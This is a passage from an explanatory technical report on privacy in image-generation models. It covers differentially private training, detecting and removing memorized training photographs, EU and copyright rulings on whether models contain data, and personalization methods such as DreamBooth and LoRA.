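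The allowance $\delta$ has to be tiny, because a program that did nothing but publish each picture with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition. Run on the 2.32 billion English image-text pairs in LAION-5B with $\delta=10^{-5}$, it would publish about 23,000 pictures. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of twelve methods, points out that $\delta$ should be far below one divided by the number of pictures, and that many earlier studies used $10^{-5}$ regardless.

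### How the training works

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes as the predominant technique for diffusion models. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each batch of pictures, a list of numbers that shows how to change each parameter to lower the loss. DP-SGD limits what any one picture can add to it:

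1. The program draws a random batch, giving every picture the same small chance of being included.
2. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each picture in the batch.
3. It clips the gradients, which means that it shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit $C$ to length $C$.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the sum, and uses the result to update the parameters.
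5. It adds the privacy cost of this step to a running total and stops when the budget is spent.

With batch size $B$, learning rate $\eta$ and noise level $\sigma$, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i}\min\left\{1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right\}g_i+\sigma C z\right)$$

where $z$ is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Because of the clipping, adding or removing Nora's snapshot changes the sum by at most $C$, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. What thousands of birthday pictures have in common still adds up and stands out from the noise, so the network can learn it.

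The accounting in the last step reflects that any given picture is missing from most batches, so each training step uses less of the privacy budget. After training, the developer can generate any number of pictures without using more of the budget, because anything computed from the model alone has the same privacy guarantee as the model.

### Why image generators are hard to train this way

Nasr and colleagues tried DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, the small-image dataset used in their extraction tests. Training failed every time, even with $\varepsilon$ around 50, which gives practically no protection. Clipping alone or noise alone also caused it to fail. They didn't establish why, but diffusion models have several features that make private training difficult.

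The noise mixed into a picture is different each time the picture is used, so the picture's gradient varies a great deal. DP-SGD adds further noise. Ordinary training averages out the variation by taking a very large number of steps, but with differential privacy each step uses up some of the privacy budget. Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023) note in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* that a standard diffusion model trains on CIFAR-10 for 800,000 steps, more than ten times as many as a typical image classifier. At 128 pictures per step, each of the 50,000 pictures is used about 2,000 times.

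Noise is a bigger problem for large networks because every parameter receives it. With $p$ parameters, the noise vector has a length of about $\sigma C\sqrt{p}$. For 80 million parameters and $\sigma=1$, that is about $9{,}000C$, whereas the sum of 128 clipped gradients has a length of at most $128C$. Some of the noise cancels out over many steps, but ordinary batches are still too small.

Larger batches help because the sum of the gradients grows with the number of pictures, while the noise stays the same. Each step then uses more of the privacy budget, since each picture is more likely to be in the batch, but the benefit usually outweighs this. Ghalebikesabi's team used batches of up to 32,768 pictures. For one medical collection they took only 200 steps with 16,384 pictures each, so each picture was used about 11 times. In *DP-LDMs*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2023) increased the batch size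 from 512 to 8,192 when training on celebrity faces with $\varepsilon=10$. This improved the FID score from 17.2 to 14.3 (lower is better).

In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022) reduced the variation in the gradients by drawing several noise levels and noise patterns for each picture in the batch and averaging the losses before clipping. Each picture still contributes only one clipped gradient, so the extra draws take computing time but use no extra privacy budget. With $K$ draws, the variance of the loss falls in proportion to $1/K$. On a collection of handwritten digits with $\varepsilon=1$, going from one draw to 32 lowered the FID score from 76.9 to 34.8. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also cropped and flipped the pictures at random and averaged over as many as 128 versions of each.

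Dockhorn and colleagues also kept their networks small. The one they trained on faces had 1.8 million parameters, while Stable Diffusion has about 500 times as many.

### Results for faces and medical images

Models trained from scratch with differential privacy have produced poor images of varied subjects. On CIFAR-10, Dockhorn and colleagues' method had an FID score of 97.7 (lower is better), and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues could not recognize any of the ten kinds of object in its images. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues lowered the score to 9.8 with $\varepsilon=10$ by first training a model on ImageNet in the ordinary way and then fine-tuning it (training it further) with DP-SGD. The CIFAR-10 models that Nasr and colleagues trained in the ordinary way averaged 3.5.

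Later methods fine-tune only part of a pretrained model, so fewer parameters receive noise. Liu and colleagues adjusted about a tenth of the parameters, mostly in the attention layers, which help relate the caption to the picture. They were the first to generate 256-by-256-pixel faces from written descriptions with a differential privacy guarantee. *DP-SAPF* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the private pictures to choose which parts to adjust. It computes a noisy gradient for each part and fine-tunes those with the largest gradients, where the noise does the least damage.

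| Pictures | Model at the start | FID, ε = 1 | FID, ε = 10 | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 32 × 32 | None | 71.8 | 21.1 | Dockhorn and colleagues |
| Faces, 64 × 64 | Trained on ImageNet | 21.1 | 14.3 | Liu and colleagues |
| Faces, 256 × 256 | Trained on ImageNet | 25.6 | 19.0 | Liu and colleagues |
| Faces, 256 × 256, from captions | Trained on LAION-400M | – | 15.6 | Liu and colleagues |
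| Faces, 256 × 256 | Realistic Vision | 23.5 | 19.2 | Gong and colleagues |
| Lymph node tissue, 96 × 96 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 70.4 | 55.3 | Gong and colleagues |
| Retinal scans, 128 × 128 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 85.4 | 77.9 | Gong and colleagues |

Scores aren't strictly comparable across collections and picture sizes, but the faces are evidently much better than the medical pictures. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, the 2026 method scored about 25 with $\varepsilon=10$, and ordinary fine-tuning scored 12.9.

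The method's lead over its competitors may be exaggerated. Researchers often train a classifier on generated pictures alone and test it on real ones. In the 2026 study, a classifier trained on faces from an older method, DP-LoRA, told men from women with 66.3% accuracy. In Gong and colleagues' own benchmark a year earlier, the same method had reached 92.5% with the same privacy budget. The benchmark used smaller pictures and different settings, so the older method may have been badly tuned for the new test.

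The best methods in the benchmark reached 92.1% on this task with $\varepsilon=1$ and 95.0% with $\varepsilon=10$, compared with 97.7% for a classifier trained on the real photographs. These figures are slightly too high, because they come from whichever version of the classifier did best on the real test pictures. Gong and colleagues themselves criticize this practice, since it also uses private pictures without accounting for the privacy loss. A generator whose pictures can teach a classifier to tell men from women may still fail to produce convincing portraits.

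Medical results vary widely. With $\varepsilon=10$, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues generated pictures of lymph node tissue, and a classifier trained on them detected tumour cells with 91.1% accuracy. The best classifier trained on real pictures without privacy reached 96.5%. For retinal scans in four categories, the 2026 method reached at most 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Small collections are also a problem. In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026), the FID score of a diffusion model trained on a few handwritten digits rose from 66.93 to 182.84 as the noise increased. A small clinic would probably get little use out of such a model.

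Some methods avoid training on the private pictures. One called PE has a public model generate pictures, keeps those most similar to the private ones, and generates variations of them, adding noise to the selection to protect privacy. Starting from a medical version of Stable Diffusion, it scored 40.7 on lymph node tissue with $\varepsilon=10$, better than the 2026 fine-tuning method's 89.4. But classifiers trained on its pictures were less accurate, at 70.2% compared with 80.1%.

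A published $\varepsilon$ is reliable only if the proof and the code behind it are correct. The method DP-Promise reported an FID score of 6.0 on small face images with $\varepsilon=10$, much better than competing methods, but Gong and colleagues argue in the benchmark that it doesn't strictly satisfy differential privacy. Dockhorn and colleagues proved that another method, DPGEN, leaks information despite its stated guarantee.

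### One photograph or one person

These studies protect single pictures. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026), for example, calls two datasets neighbours if they differ by one image. But CelebA, the collection behind the results for faces, has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, or about 20 of each. To find out what the guarantee means for a person with 20 photographs, one can remove the photographs one at a time and apply the inequality at each step. If $D_{20}$ is the dataset without any of them,

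$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{20\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_{20})\in S]+\delta\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{19\varepsilon}\right)$$

For a person who appears in 20 photographs, a budget of 1 per photograph becomes a budget of 20, and the factor rises from 2.7 to about 485 million. If a face that the model invents has a one-in-a-million chance of matching this person, multiplying that chance by the larger factor gives a limit of 485. No probability can exceed 1, so the limit rules nothing out. The allowance also grows, from $\delta=10^{-6}$ to about 282. A model could therefore satisfy the guarantee for every photograph and still draw the person every time somebody enters their name.

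The inequality gives only an upper limit, so the actual privacy loss may be smaller, and a calculation tailored to DP-SGD may give a tighter limit. But a developer who advertises $\varepsilon=1$ per picture has promised almost nothing to a child with hundreds of photographs on a family blog. The same goes for a person whose portrait appears at 400 web addresses, because the copies count as 400 records unless the developer removes the duplicates first. Removing them takes much less computation than training with differential privacy.

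Person-level privacy defines two datasets as neighbours if they differ by all the photographs of one person. The training program then has to combine the gradients of each person's photographs before clipping, so that nobody can change the sum by more than $C$, whether they have one photograph or 400. Grouping photographs this way leaves fewer records, so the same noise would harm the model more. CelebA, for example, would have 10,177 records, one per person, instead of 202,599, one per photograph.

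An identity-level guarantee also requires knowing who is in each picture, which web data doesn't record. Many captions name nobody, different people share a name, and a group photograph counts as data about everyone in it. Face recognition is intrusive, and its mistakes would weaken the guarantee. If the software splits a boy's 400 photographs among five supposed people, his privacy budget is five times the stated one. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) pursues identity-level guarantees for images, but the methods in the table above don't offer them.

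A developer could partly protect people who appear in several pictures, without identifying anyone, by treating all pictures from one website as a single record. This would cover a child who appears only on the parents' blog, but not copies of those pictures on Pinterest. A site as large as Pinterest would need to be split into smaller records, such as one per account.

Applying person-level privacy to everyone would also keep the model from learning what Barack Obama looks like. Many customers would object, so a developer would probably exempt public figures and would then have to decide who counts as one.

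### Private fine-tuning of a web-trained model

In all but one row of the table, the researchers started with a model already trained on web pictures without any privacy protection. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) objects to calling the result private, because the pictures from the earlier training get "absolutely no privacy".

Suppose a hospital takes a model trained on LAION-5B and fine-tunes it on its own patients' pictures with a strict privacy budget. The privacy guarantee covers those patients but not Lapine, whose medical photographs may have been in the earlier training data. If the model reproduced one of them, it would not violate the guarantee. Tramèr and colleagues worry that such cases would also damage trust in differential privacy where an organization applies it to all of its data, as in a census.

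They also doubt that the usual experiments show much about sensitive data. All ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 are also in ImageNet, so a model trained on ImageNet has little left to learn from the supposedly private pictures. The same objection applies to the results for faces, because LAION-400M, which is used to train the starting models, probably contains pictures of many of the celebrities in CelebA. Gong and colleagues concede that their starting models may have trained on some of the pictures they treat as sensitive.

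Fine-tuning a web-trained model privately still protects the pictures a hospital is responsible for. The web-trained model exists whether or not the hospital uses it, and most patients' scans are not on the web. Dar and colleagues found that models trained on small medical collections without protection can copy a large share of the images. A hospital also knows which scans belong to which patient, so it can offer person-level privacy. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that private fine-tuning has reduced language models' performance only modestly. Tramèr and colleagues themselves cite later work in which classifiers fine-tuned privately on chest X-rays performed nearly as well as the best non-private ones. That study didn't include a model trained from scratch, so it is unclear how much the earlier training had helped.

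This approach suits hospitals and others with private collections, provided they say whose pictures the guarantee covers. It doesn't help Nora, whose snapshot would be in the web data. To protect her, a developer would have to use differential privacy from the start, which none of these researchers did with a generator the size of Stable Diffusion. Results for classifiers suggest that such a generator would perform much worse. Tramèr and colleagues report that the best private classifier trained from scratch on ImageNet classifies 39.4% of pictures correctly with $\varepsilon=8$, compared with at least 86.7% for an ordinary one. They suggest doing the earlier training only on carefully selected pictures or on pictures whose owners have agreed, though it is an open question whether this would work as well.

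*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) proposes a compromise that treats a blurred version of each picture as public and protects only the remaining detail. The researchers trained a model on blurred pictures of animal faces and bedrooms in the ordinary way, then on the sharp versions with DP-SGD. In a snapshot of a person, the blur would hide most of the face, but the colours, the general scene and any name in the caption could remain unprotected.

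### What even a perfect guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from the trained model, not what they can learn from the training data. Even if a developer trained an entire generator with person-level privacy and a very small privacy budget, it would still have collected Nora's snapshot. The snapshot would be on the company's disks, where employees or an intruder could see it, and her name would be in the table of captions. Someone who thinks the snapshot should never have been copied from the family blog would still object.

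The guarantee also doesn't prevent personalization. The pictures of Nora that a user supplies aren't part of the original training, so its privacy budget doesn't apply to them. The adapted model relies on general knowledge of faces to draw her, and differential privacy is designed to let a model learn such knowledge.

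## Dealing with a photograph found after the model is trained

Deleting a photograph's web address from a dataset keeps the photograph out of later downloads but doesn't change a model already trained on it. The developer has several options, which take very different amounts of work. The easiest is to refuse or alter prompts that bring up the photograph, which takes at most a few seconds per image. It takes more work to find the parts of the network that respond to the photograph's caption and switch them off. The developer can also fine-tune the model until it stops reproducing the photograph. Training a new model without the photograph takes the most work.

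All of these except retraining count as machine unlearning. As *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) defines it, the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the data in question. If $D$ is the training data, $D_f$ the photographs to forget and $\theta'$ the parameters of the changed model, then

$$\theta'\approx\text{Train}(D\setminus D_f)$$

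Developers can't easily check whether a photograph's influence has been removed, because they would need to compare the model with one retrained without the photograph, and they want to avoid paying for that retraining. Verma and colleagues estimated the cost of finding an imitation threshold, which would take about 17 training runs, and their estimate works out to roughly $600,000 per run.

*eval-unlearn* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning methods, reports that retraining on cleaned data is expensive and often ineffective, because models can still produce an unwanted subject by combining parts they learned from other images. This is a problem for broad subjects such as nudity, but hardly matters for near-copies of a single photograph.

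### Recognizing prompts that trigger a copy

A prompt that triggers a near-copy has an unusually strong pull on the network's noise prediction. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured the average distance between the predictions with the caption $c$ and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$ over $T$ steps:

$$d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\rVert$$

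The gap $d$ between the two predictions stays small with an ordinary prompt but, as expected from the derivation by Kim and colleagues, is large from the first step when the caption triggers copying. Both predictions can later settle on the photograph, so a small gap late in the process is not evidence for or against copying.

Wen and colleagues tested the measure on 500 captions known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2,000 other prompts. They set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of the other prompts by mistake. After one step of generating one image, which took 0.2 seconds, the measure caught 76% of the triggering captions. After ten steps, which took about two seconds, it caught 94%. The older method, which checks whether finished images resemble one another, caught 52% and took 40 seconds to generate the 16 images it needed. Captions that reproduce only a shared layout are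 harder to catch because they tend to steer the model less strongly.

A false alarm rate of 1% is still high for a busy service. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a copy, then among a million prompts the ten-step test would catch 94 of the 100 that do and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged prompts would trigger a copy. Refusing them all would annoy many customers, so it is better to alter the flagged prompts and generate the images anyway. A developer who already knows which photograph to block could also compare each finished image with an embedding of that photograph.

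Banning a word from prompts is a poor way to stop a model from reproducing a photograph. Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" to stop its model from imitating a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, but Wen and colleagues note that other prompts could still recreate it. They also measured how much each word of a caption contributes to reproducing a training image, and found that some of the most important were symbols or seemingly trivial words. Banning a private person's name might therefore not stop a model from reproducing her photograph.

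The same researchers also adjusted the encoded prompt until its pull fell to a set level, which took up to six seconds per prompt. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) compares this with adding random tokens to the prompt and with its own method, which switches off neurons. The table shows the median results for captions that trigger exact copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Treatment | Similarity to the training image | Match with the prompt |
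|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| One random token added | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Four random tokens added | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Ten random tokens added | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Encoded prompt adjusted | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Selected neurons switched off | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Random neurons switched off | 0.80 | 0.32 |

Kim and No suggest changing the padding of every prompt, which makes detection unnecessary. But all changes to prompts are made by the software around the network, so anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without them.

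### Where a memorized picture sits in the network

If a network kept each memorized picture in a small, separate place, developers could delete the picture before releasing the model. Hintersdorf and colleagues looked for such places among the network's neurons (units that each output one number), mainly in the layers that pass information from the prompt to the picture. Their method, NeMo, first picks out neurons that respond unusually strongly to a caption that triggers a memorized picture. It then switches these neurons off and turns them back on one at a time to see which ones the copying depends on.

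Half of the captions that triggered exact copies involved at most four neurons, and 28 of them involved only one. For captions that brought back a shared layout, the median was 21 neurons. Two neurons in the first of these layers accounted for 17% of the exact copies. One is associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. Switching off as many as 750 neurons did not noticeably reduce the general quality of the model's pictures.

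In November 2026, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* traced copying to somewhat larger components called attention heads, which link parts of the emerging picture to parts of the prompt. The researchers compared what each head attends to with and without the caption. For memorized images, the difference was exceptionally large in a few heads in the first four of 16 layers. Suppressing the three most affected heads in each of these layers greatly reduced copying, while suppressing the three least affected had almost no effect.

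The researchers then removed only the part of each selected head's output that comes from the caption. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, average similarity to the training images fell from 0.51 to 0.16, and the match with the prompt fell from 0.30 to 0.26. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, similarity fell from 0.63 to 0.27. Making the same change only in the other twelve layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 also reduced similarity, to 0.22, but damaged the match with the prompt much more. The early layers are therefore the best place to intervene, although other layers are also involved.

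In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) dispute that such methods remove anything. Several of them had worked on NeMo. They searched for other encoded inputs that would make models produce the pictures again after NeMo or a second method, Wanda, had disabled parts of the network. An image counted as reproducible if at least one of ten attempts closely matched it.

| Model and treatment | Reproducible from the original captions | Reproducible after the search |
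|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

The pictures this search found must have come largely from the network rather than from the search itself, because the same search recovered practically none of the training images that the model had not memorized. A far longer search, however, can force a model to draw any picture at all.

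The researchers give three further reasons to think that memorization isn't local. They searched for inputs that produce one particular picture, starting from 100 random points. All 100 searches succeeded, and the inputs they found were scattered widely across the space of possible inputs. Different inputs that led to the same picture also caused about as much variation in the network's activity as captions of different pictures did. Finally, NeMo and Wanda selected different parts of the network for different inputs, even when those inputs led to the same picture. Disabling ten times as many connections with Wanda removed the pictures but badly damaged the model.

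The findings are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already noted that the neurons they identified trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out. A few neurons or heads may well carry the signal from a caption to a picture whose details are spread over the whole network. Blocking that signal is useful because it stops people from retrieving the picture by typing the caption, but it doesn't remove the picture from the network.

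The search in *Finding Dori* also uses the photograph as a guide, so it wouldn't count as extraction under Nasr and colleagues' definition. It shows that a model has retained a photograph, but not that someone who has never seen the photograph could obtain it.

### Fine-tuning a photograph away

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that removing a memorized picture requires changing the whole network. They first generated substitutes using a model with blocked neurons or connections. These substitutes resemble the memorized picture in content and style without copying it. They then repeatedly searched for inputs that still produced the original and trained the model to return the substitutes for those inputs. They also trained it on ordinary pictures from LAION's data, which preserved its general abilities.

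After five passes, the search could bring back only 2% of the memorized images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% in Stable Diffusion 2.0. General picture quality in the older model improved slightly, with its FID score falling from 14.4 to 13.6. SISS, an earlier method for removing individual pictures, left 39% of the images reproducible after the search. ESD and Concept Ablation, which developers use to remove broad subjects such as a painting style, left 98% and 97% reproducible. Training only a small add-on to the network didn't work either.

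These results are the best evidence so far that a developer can remove a known photograph without retraining. However, the researchers tested the model with the same kind of search they had used to train it, so a different kind might find more. Erased material can also return when somebody trains a model further. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that an erased Van Gogh style came back after fine-tuning on unrelated data, and proposes an extra step to make erasure more durable. It is less clear whether a single photograph would return as easily.

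When the picture shows a person, the developer needs to check the substitutes, because a new portrait can differ enough from the original to pass a test for copying and still show the same face. The developer could compare face embeddings and discard any substitute that resembles the person too closely.

Removing one photograph won't help a boy who appears in 400 different ones on his parents' blog. Methods for removing broad subjects fit his case better, because they work on everything the model connects with a name. The developer would have to cover his nicknames too, and the removal might also affect other people with the same name.

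### When a model counts as personal data

In the European Union, a developer's duties depend partly on whether the model itself holds personal data. Ireland's data protection regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body responsible for consistent application of the GDPR. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the probability that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the probability that somebody obtains such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

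Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include how unusual the training records are, what other information people have, how much time and money an attempt would take, and what technology is available. A model that only a company's employees can use may therefore pass even if a published one would fail. A published model that passes today might also fail in a few years, once extraction methods improve.

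The probability of extracting personal data from the model must be insignificant for every person in the training data. Even if the average is low, one photograph that the model readily reproduces can be enough for the whole model to count as personal data. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", so it is arguable whether a photograph that the model rarely reproduces is enough. An extraction method that works only for someone who already has the photograph, as in *Finding Dori*, is a weaker basis for calling the model personal data than a caption that anyone can type.

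If a developer unlawfully trained a model on photographs and the model still holds personal data, regulators decide case by case whether its later use is unlawful too. Another company that deploys the model should first check how the developer obtained the data, and regulators will consider whether it made that check. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, even though the training was unlawful. Removing memorized photographs can therefore help the developer legally, if it can document that the removal worked.

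### Two copyright rulings

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich decided whether a model contains the works it was trained on. Both cases concerned copyright, so they don't settle whether a model holds personal data, but they raise the same factual question.

The London case was between Getty Images, a large photograph agency, and Stability AI. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that Stability AI had unlawfully brought Stable Diffusion into the country. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty reasoned that making the model in the United Kingdom would have infringed its copyright.

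The High Court rejected this on 4 November. It accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an "article" under copyright law, but held that an article is an infringing copy only if it contains a copy of the work. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025), the court found that training on the photographs had altered the model's parameters, but that the parameters never stored the photographs' visual information.

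A week later, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite result in a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, had brought against OpenAI. ChatGPT had returned the lyrics of nine German songs largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model contained the lyrics in a reproducible form and that this was itself a copy, even though the model stored them only as numerical parameters. It also held that the copyright exception for text and data mining did not apply. The ruling was open to appeal.

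The Munich and London courts heard different evidence and arguments. In Munich, ChatGPT's output of the lyrics was good evidence that the model contained them, whereas Getty argued in London that a model could be an infringing copy without containing one. The London finding is also hard to apply to every training image, since Stable Diffusion can return Ann Graham Lotz's portrait almost unchanged. A court that saw the portrait beside the model's output might decide differently about that photograph. The EDPB is closer to the Munich ruling, because it accepts that parameters can retain personal data in mathematical form.

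Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and the judge said the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the case was going before the Court of Appeal. In a separate case, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model's answers infringe copyright. A court can decide whether a developer is liable for a model's output without deciding what the model contains.

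### Orders to delete a model

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models as well as data. In a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, the FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept the photographs of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Under a settlement that became final in 2021, Everalbum had to delete those photographs, the face embeddings it had made without users' consent, and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. A 2023 order also required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete customers' images and the algorithms developed from them.

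Such orders remove the advantage that a company gained from the photographs. If Everalbum had been required to delete only the pictures, it could have kept the software it built with them. But both companies had dealt directly with the people concerned, and Everalbum had broken promises to them. A developer who collects pictures from the web has usually made no promises to the people in them, so the FTC would need a different argument.

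The scale of the violation also matters. Everalbum's users supplied a substantial part of the training material, whereas a single patient's photograph may be one of billions. European regulators also have to choose measures that are appropriate, necessary and proportionate. They could order a company to erase a model in a serious case, but one photograph that the company can remove by fine-tuning would rarely justify that. The case for erasure would be stronger if a developer had knowingly trained on thousands of stolen medical pictures.

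### A clinic photograph in a released model

Suppose a company released an image generator a year ago as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters, and thousands of people have. A patient now writes that a photograph from her clinic is in the training data. The company searches the data and finds 41 copies, 38 of them with the same caption, which describes an operation but doesn't name her. The model is therefore unlikely to produce her likeness from her name, but there is a real chance it could produce a near-copy of the photograph.

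With her permission, the company generates 500 images from each of the captions and compares them with the photograph. Of the 500 images from the main caption, 30 are near-copies, a rate of 6%. If no image had matched and the captions had affected the noise prediction no more than usual, the company could reasonably have left the model alone. It would then have excluded the photograph from its next training run and told her what it had tested.

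On its own website, the company can block any generated image that closely matches the photograph, starting the same day. It then fine-tunes the whole model on substitute images that don't show her face. To check whether this worked, it generates 3,000 new images from the caption. If none match, the caption probably reproduces the photograph less than 0.1% of the time. The company should also have somebody try to recover the photograph with a method that wasn't used in the fine-tuning.

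Next, the company replaces the files on its download page and asks other sites to replace their copies. It should also contact people who have built on the model, since versions they have trained further can reproduce the same photographs, as Realistic Vision does. The announcement must not mention the caption, because anyone with the old files could then enter it and get the picture. Including the removal in an update with other improvements would be safer.

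A European regulator would probably conclude that the old version of the model holds the patient's health data, because anyone can download it and generate her photograph from a plain caption. Companies that keep using it after hearing of the problem would have trouble showing that they had checked it properly.

Retraining immediately would cost far more and wouldn't recall any copies. The company can instead wait for its next planned training run, remove the duplicates beforehand, and skip any picture during training if its caption starts to influence the model's output too strongly. Skipping pictures this way added about 10% to the training time in Wen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment. If the 41 copies turned out to be part of a leak of thousands of patients' pictures, the company should withdraw the model and retrain it, because it could hardly test and remove all those pictures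 one by one.

People who saved the original files can still produce the photograph, and the company has to tell the patient so. The company can make it less likely that they will by getting the 41 web pages and the dataset rows taken down, since fewer people would come across the caption.

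## Making a likeness from a few supplied photographs

Even if a developer removes every picture of Nora from the training data, somebody with a few photographs of her can still make the model draw her, and she may never find out. This technique, called personalization, takes far fewer photographs than a base model needs to learn a face during its original training.

### How a model takes on a new face

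*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes the whole model on three to five pictures of a subject. Each picture gets a caption that joins a rare word to an ordinary one, such as "a [rare word] dog". The ordinary word draws on what the model has already learned about dogs. The rare word has hardly any meaning of its own, so the model comes to associate it with whatever distinguishes this dog from others.

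After such training, the model may draw the same dog whenever somebody asks for any dog. Ruiz and colleagues prevent this by having the original model generate ordinary pictures of dogs and training on those as well. In the notation used earlier, the program minimizes the average of

$$\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_{\text{new}})\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert \epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(x'_{t'},t',c_{\text{class}})\rVert^2$$

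Here $x$ is a supplied photograph whose caption contains the new word, $x'$ is a generated picture with the plain caption "a dog", and $\lambda$ sets how much the generated pictures count. The first term trains the model to generate the dog in the supplied photographs, and the second preserves its ability to generate other dogs.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the model's own parameters alone and trains a small add-on. Most of the parameters belong to large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix $W$, LoRA learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and the adapted model uses

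$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the add-on holds only 32,000. A file this small is easy to share, but it does nothing without the base model.

Other models take a reference photograph directly, so the user doesn't have to train anything. An extra network turns the photograph into numbers, which the generator uses alongside the prompt. *DreamTuner* (2023) works this way from a single picture, although a little fine-tuning improves the resemblance.

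| Method | Photographs of the subject | What the user trains |
|---|---|---|
| Name alone, in a base model | 234 to 527, in the original training data | Nothing |
| DreamBooth | 3 to 5 | The whole model |
| LoRA | As few as 20, sometimes about 200 | A small add-on |
| Reference photograph | 1 | Nothing |

The figures for LoRA come from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which draws on what makers of these add-ons say about their work. These figures show what people reported using, whereas the top row gives the range of imitation thresholds that Verma and colleagues originally estimated. Ruiz and colleagues tested DreamBooth on 30 objects and pets, not on people, but Creţu and colleagues consider three to ten photographs enough for people too.

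The gap is less surprising given how often the model trains on each photograph. In a collection of 2.3 billion pictures, 234 photographs are about one in ten million. In DreamBooth, half of the training pictures show the subject, always captioned with the same new word. With four photographs and a thousand training steps, the model trains on each photograph about 250 times.

### Where the face comes from

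A personalized picture of Nora combines two kinds of information. The user's photographs show what is particular to her, such as the shape of her nose. The base model, trained on pictures of millions of other people, supplies what faces have in common, such as how they look from the side or by candlelight. Ruiz and colleagues gave their model four pictures of a cat, all from the front, and it drew the same cat from behind. It must have filled in the missing view from what it had learned about other cats.

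They also tested how much the method depends on this general knowledge. They personalized a model for five subjects, with captions that used the right ordinary word for the subject, a wrong one or none, and compared embeddings of the generated and real pictures. The average similarity was 0.744 with the right word, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. A backpack captioned as a can sometimes came out cylindrical.

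Another method, Textual Inversion, leaves the network unchanged and searches for an embedding for the new word that makes the model draw the subject. In Ruiz and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion, its pictures had a similarity of 0.569 to the real ones, compared with 0.668 for DreamBooth and 0.774 between real pictures. An unchanged model can therefore draw something fairly close to a new subject if it gets the right input.

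Removing Nora's dozen photographs from the billions in the training data doesn't prevent this, because the model still learns practically as much about faces and the user still has photographs of her to supply. Deduplication, opt-outs and unlearning have the same limitation, because they all concern pictures in the training data.

### Whether a base model without faces would be safer

If personalization depends on general knowledge, a developer could try to remove that knowledge instead, by training without any faces or without sexual images. The experiment with ordinary words suggests that a model with no knowledge of faces would be a much worse starting point. OpenAI's GLIDE model, trained without pictures of people, could not draw recognizable humans from prompts. But there seems to be no published test of personalizing a model that has never trained on a face.

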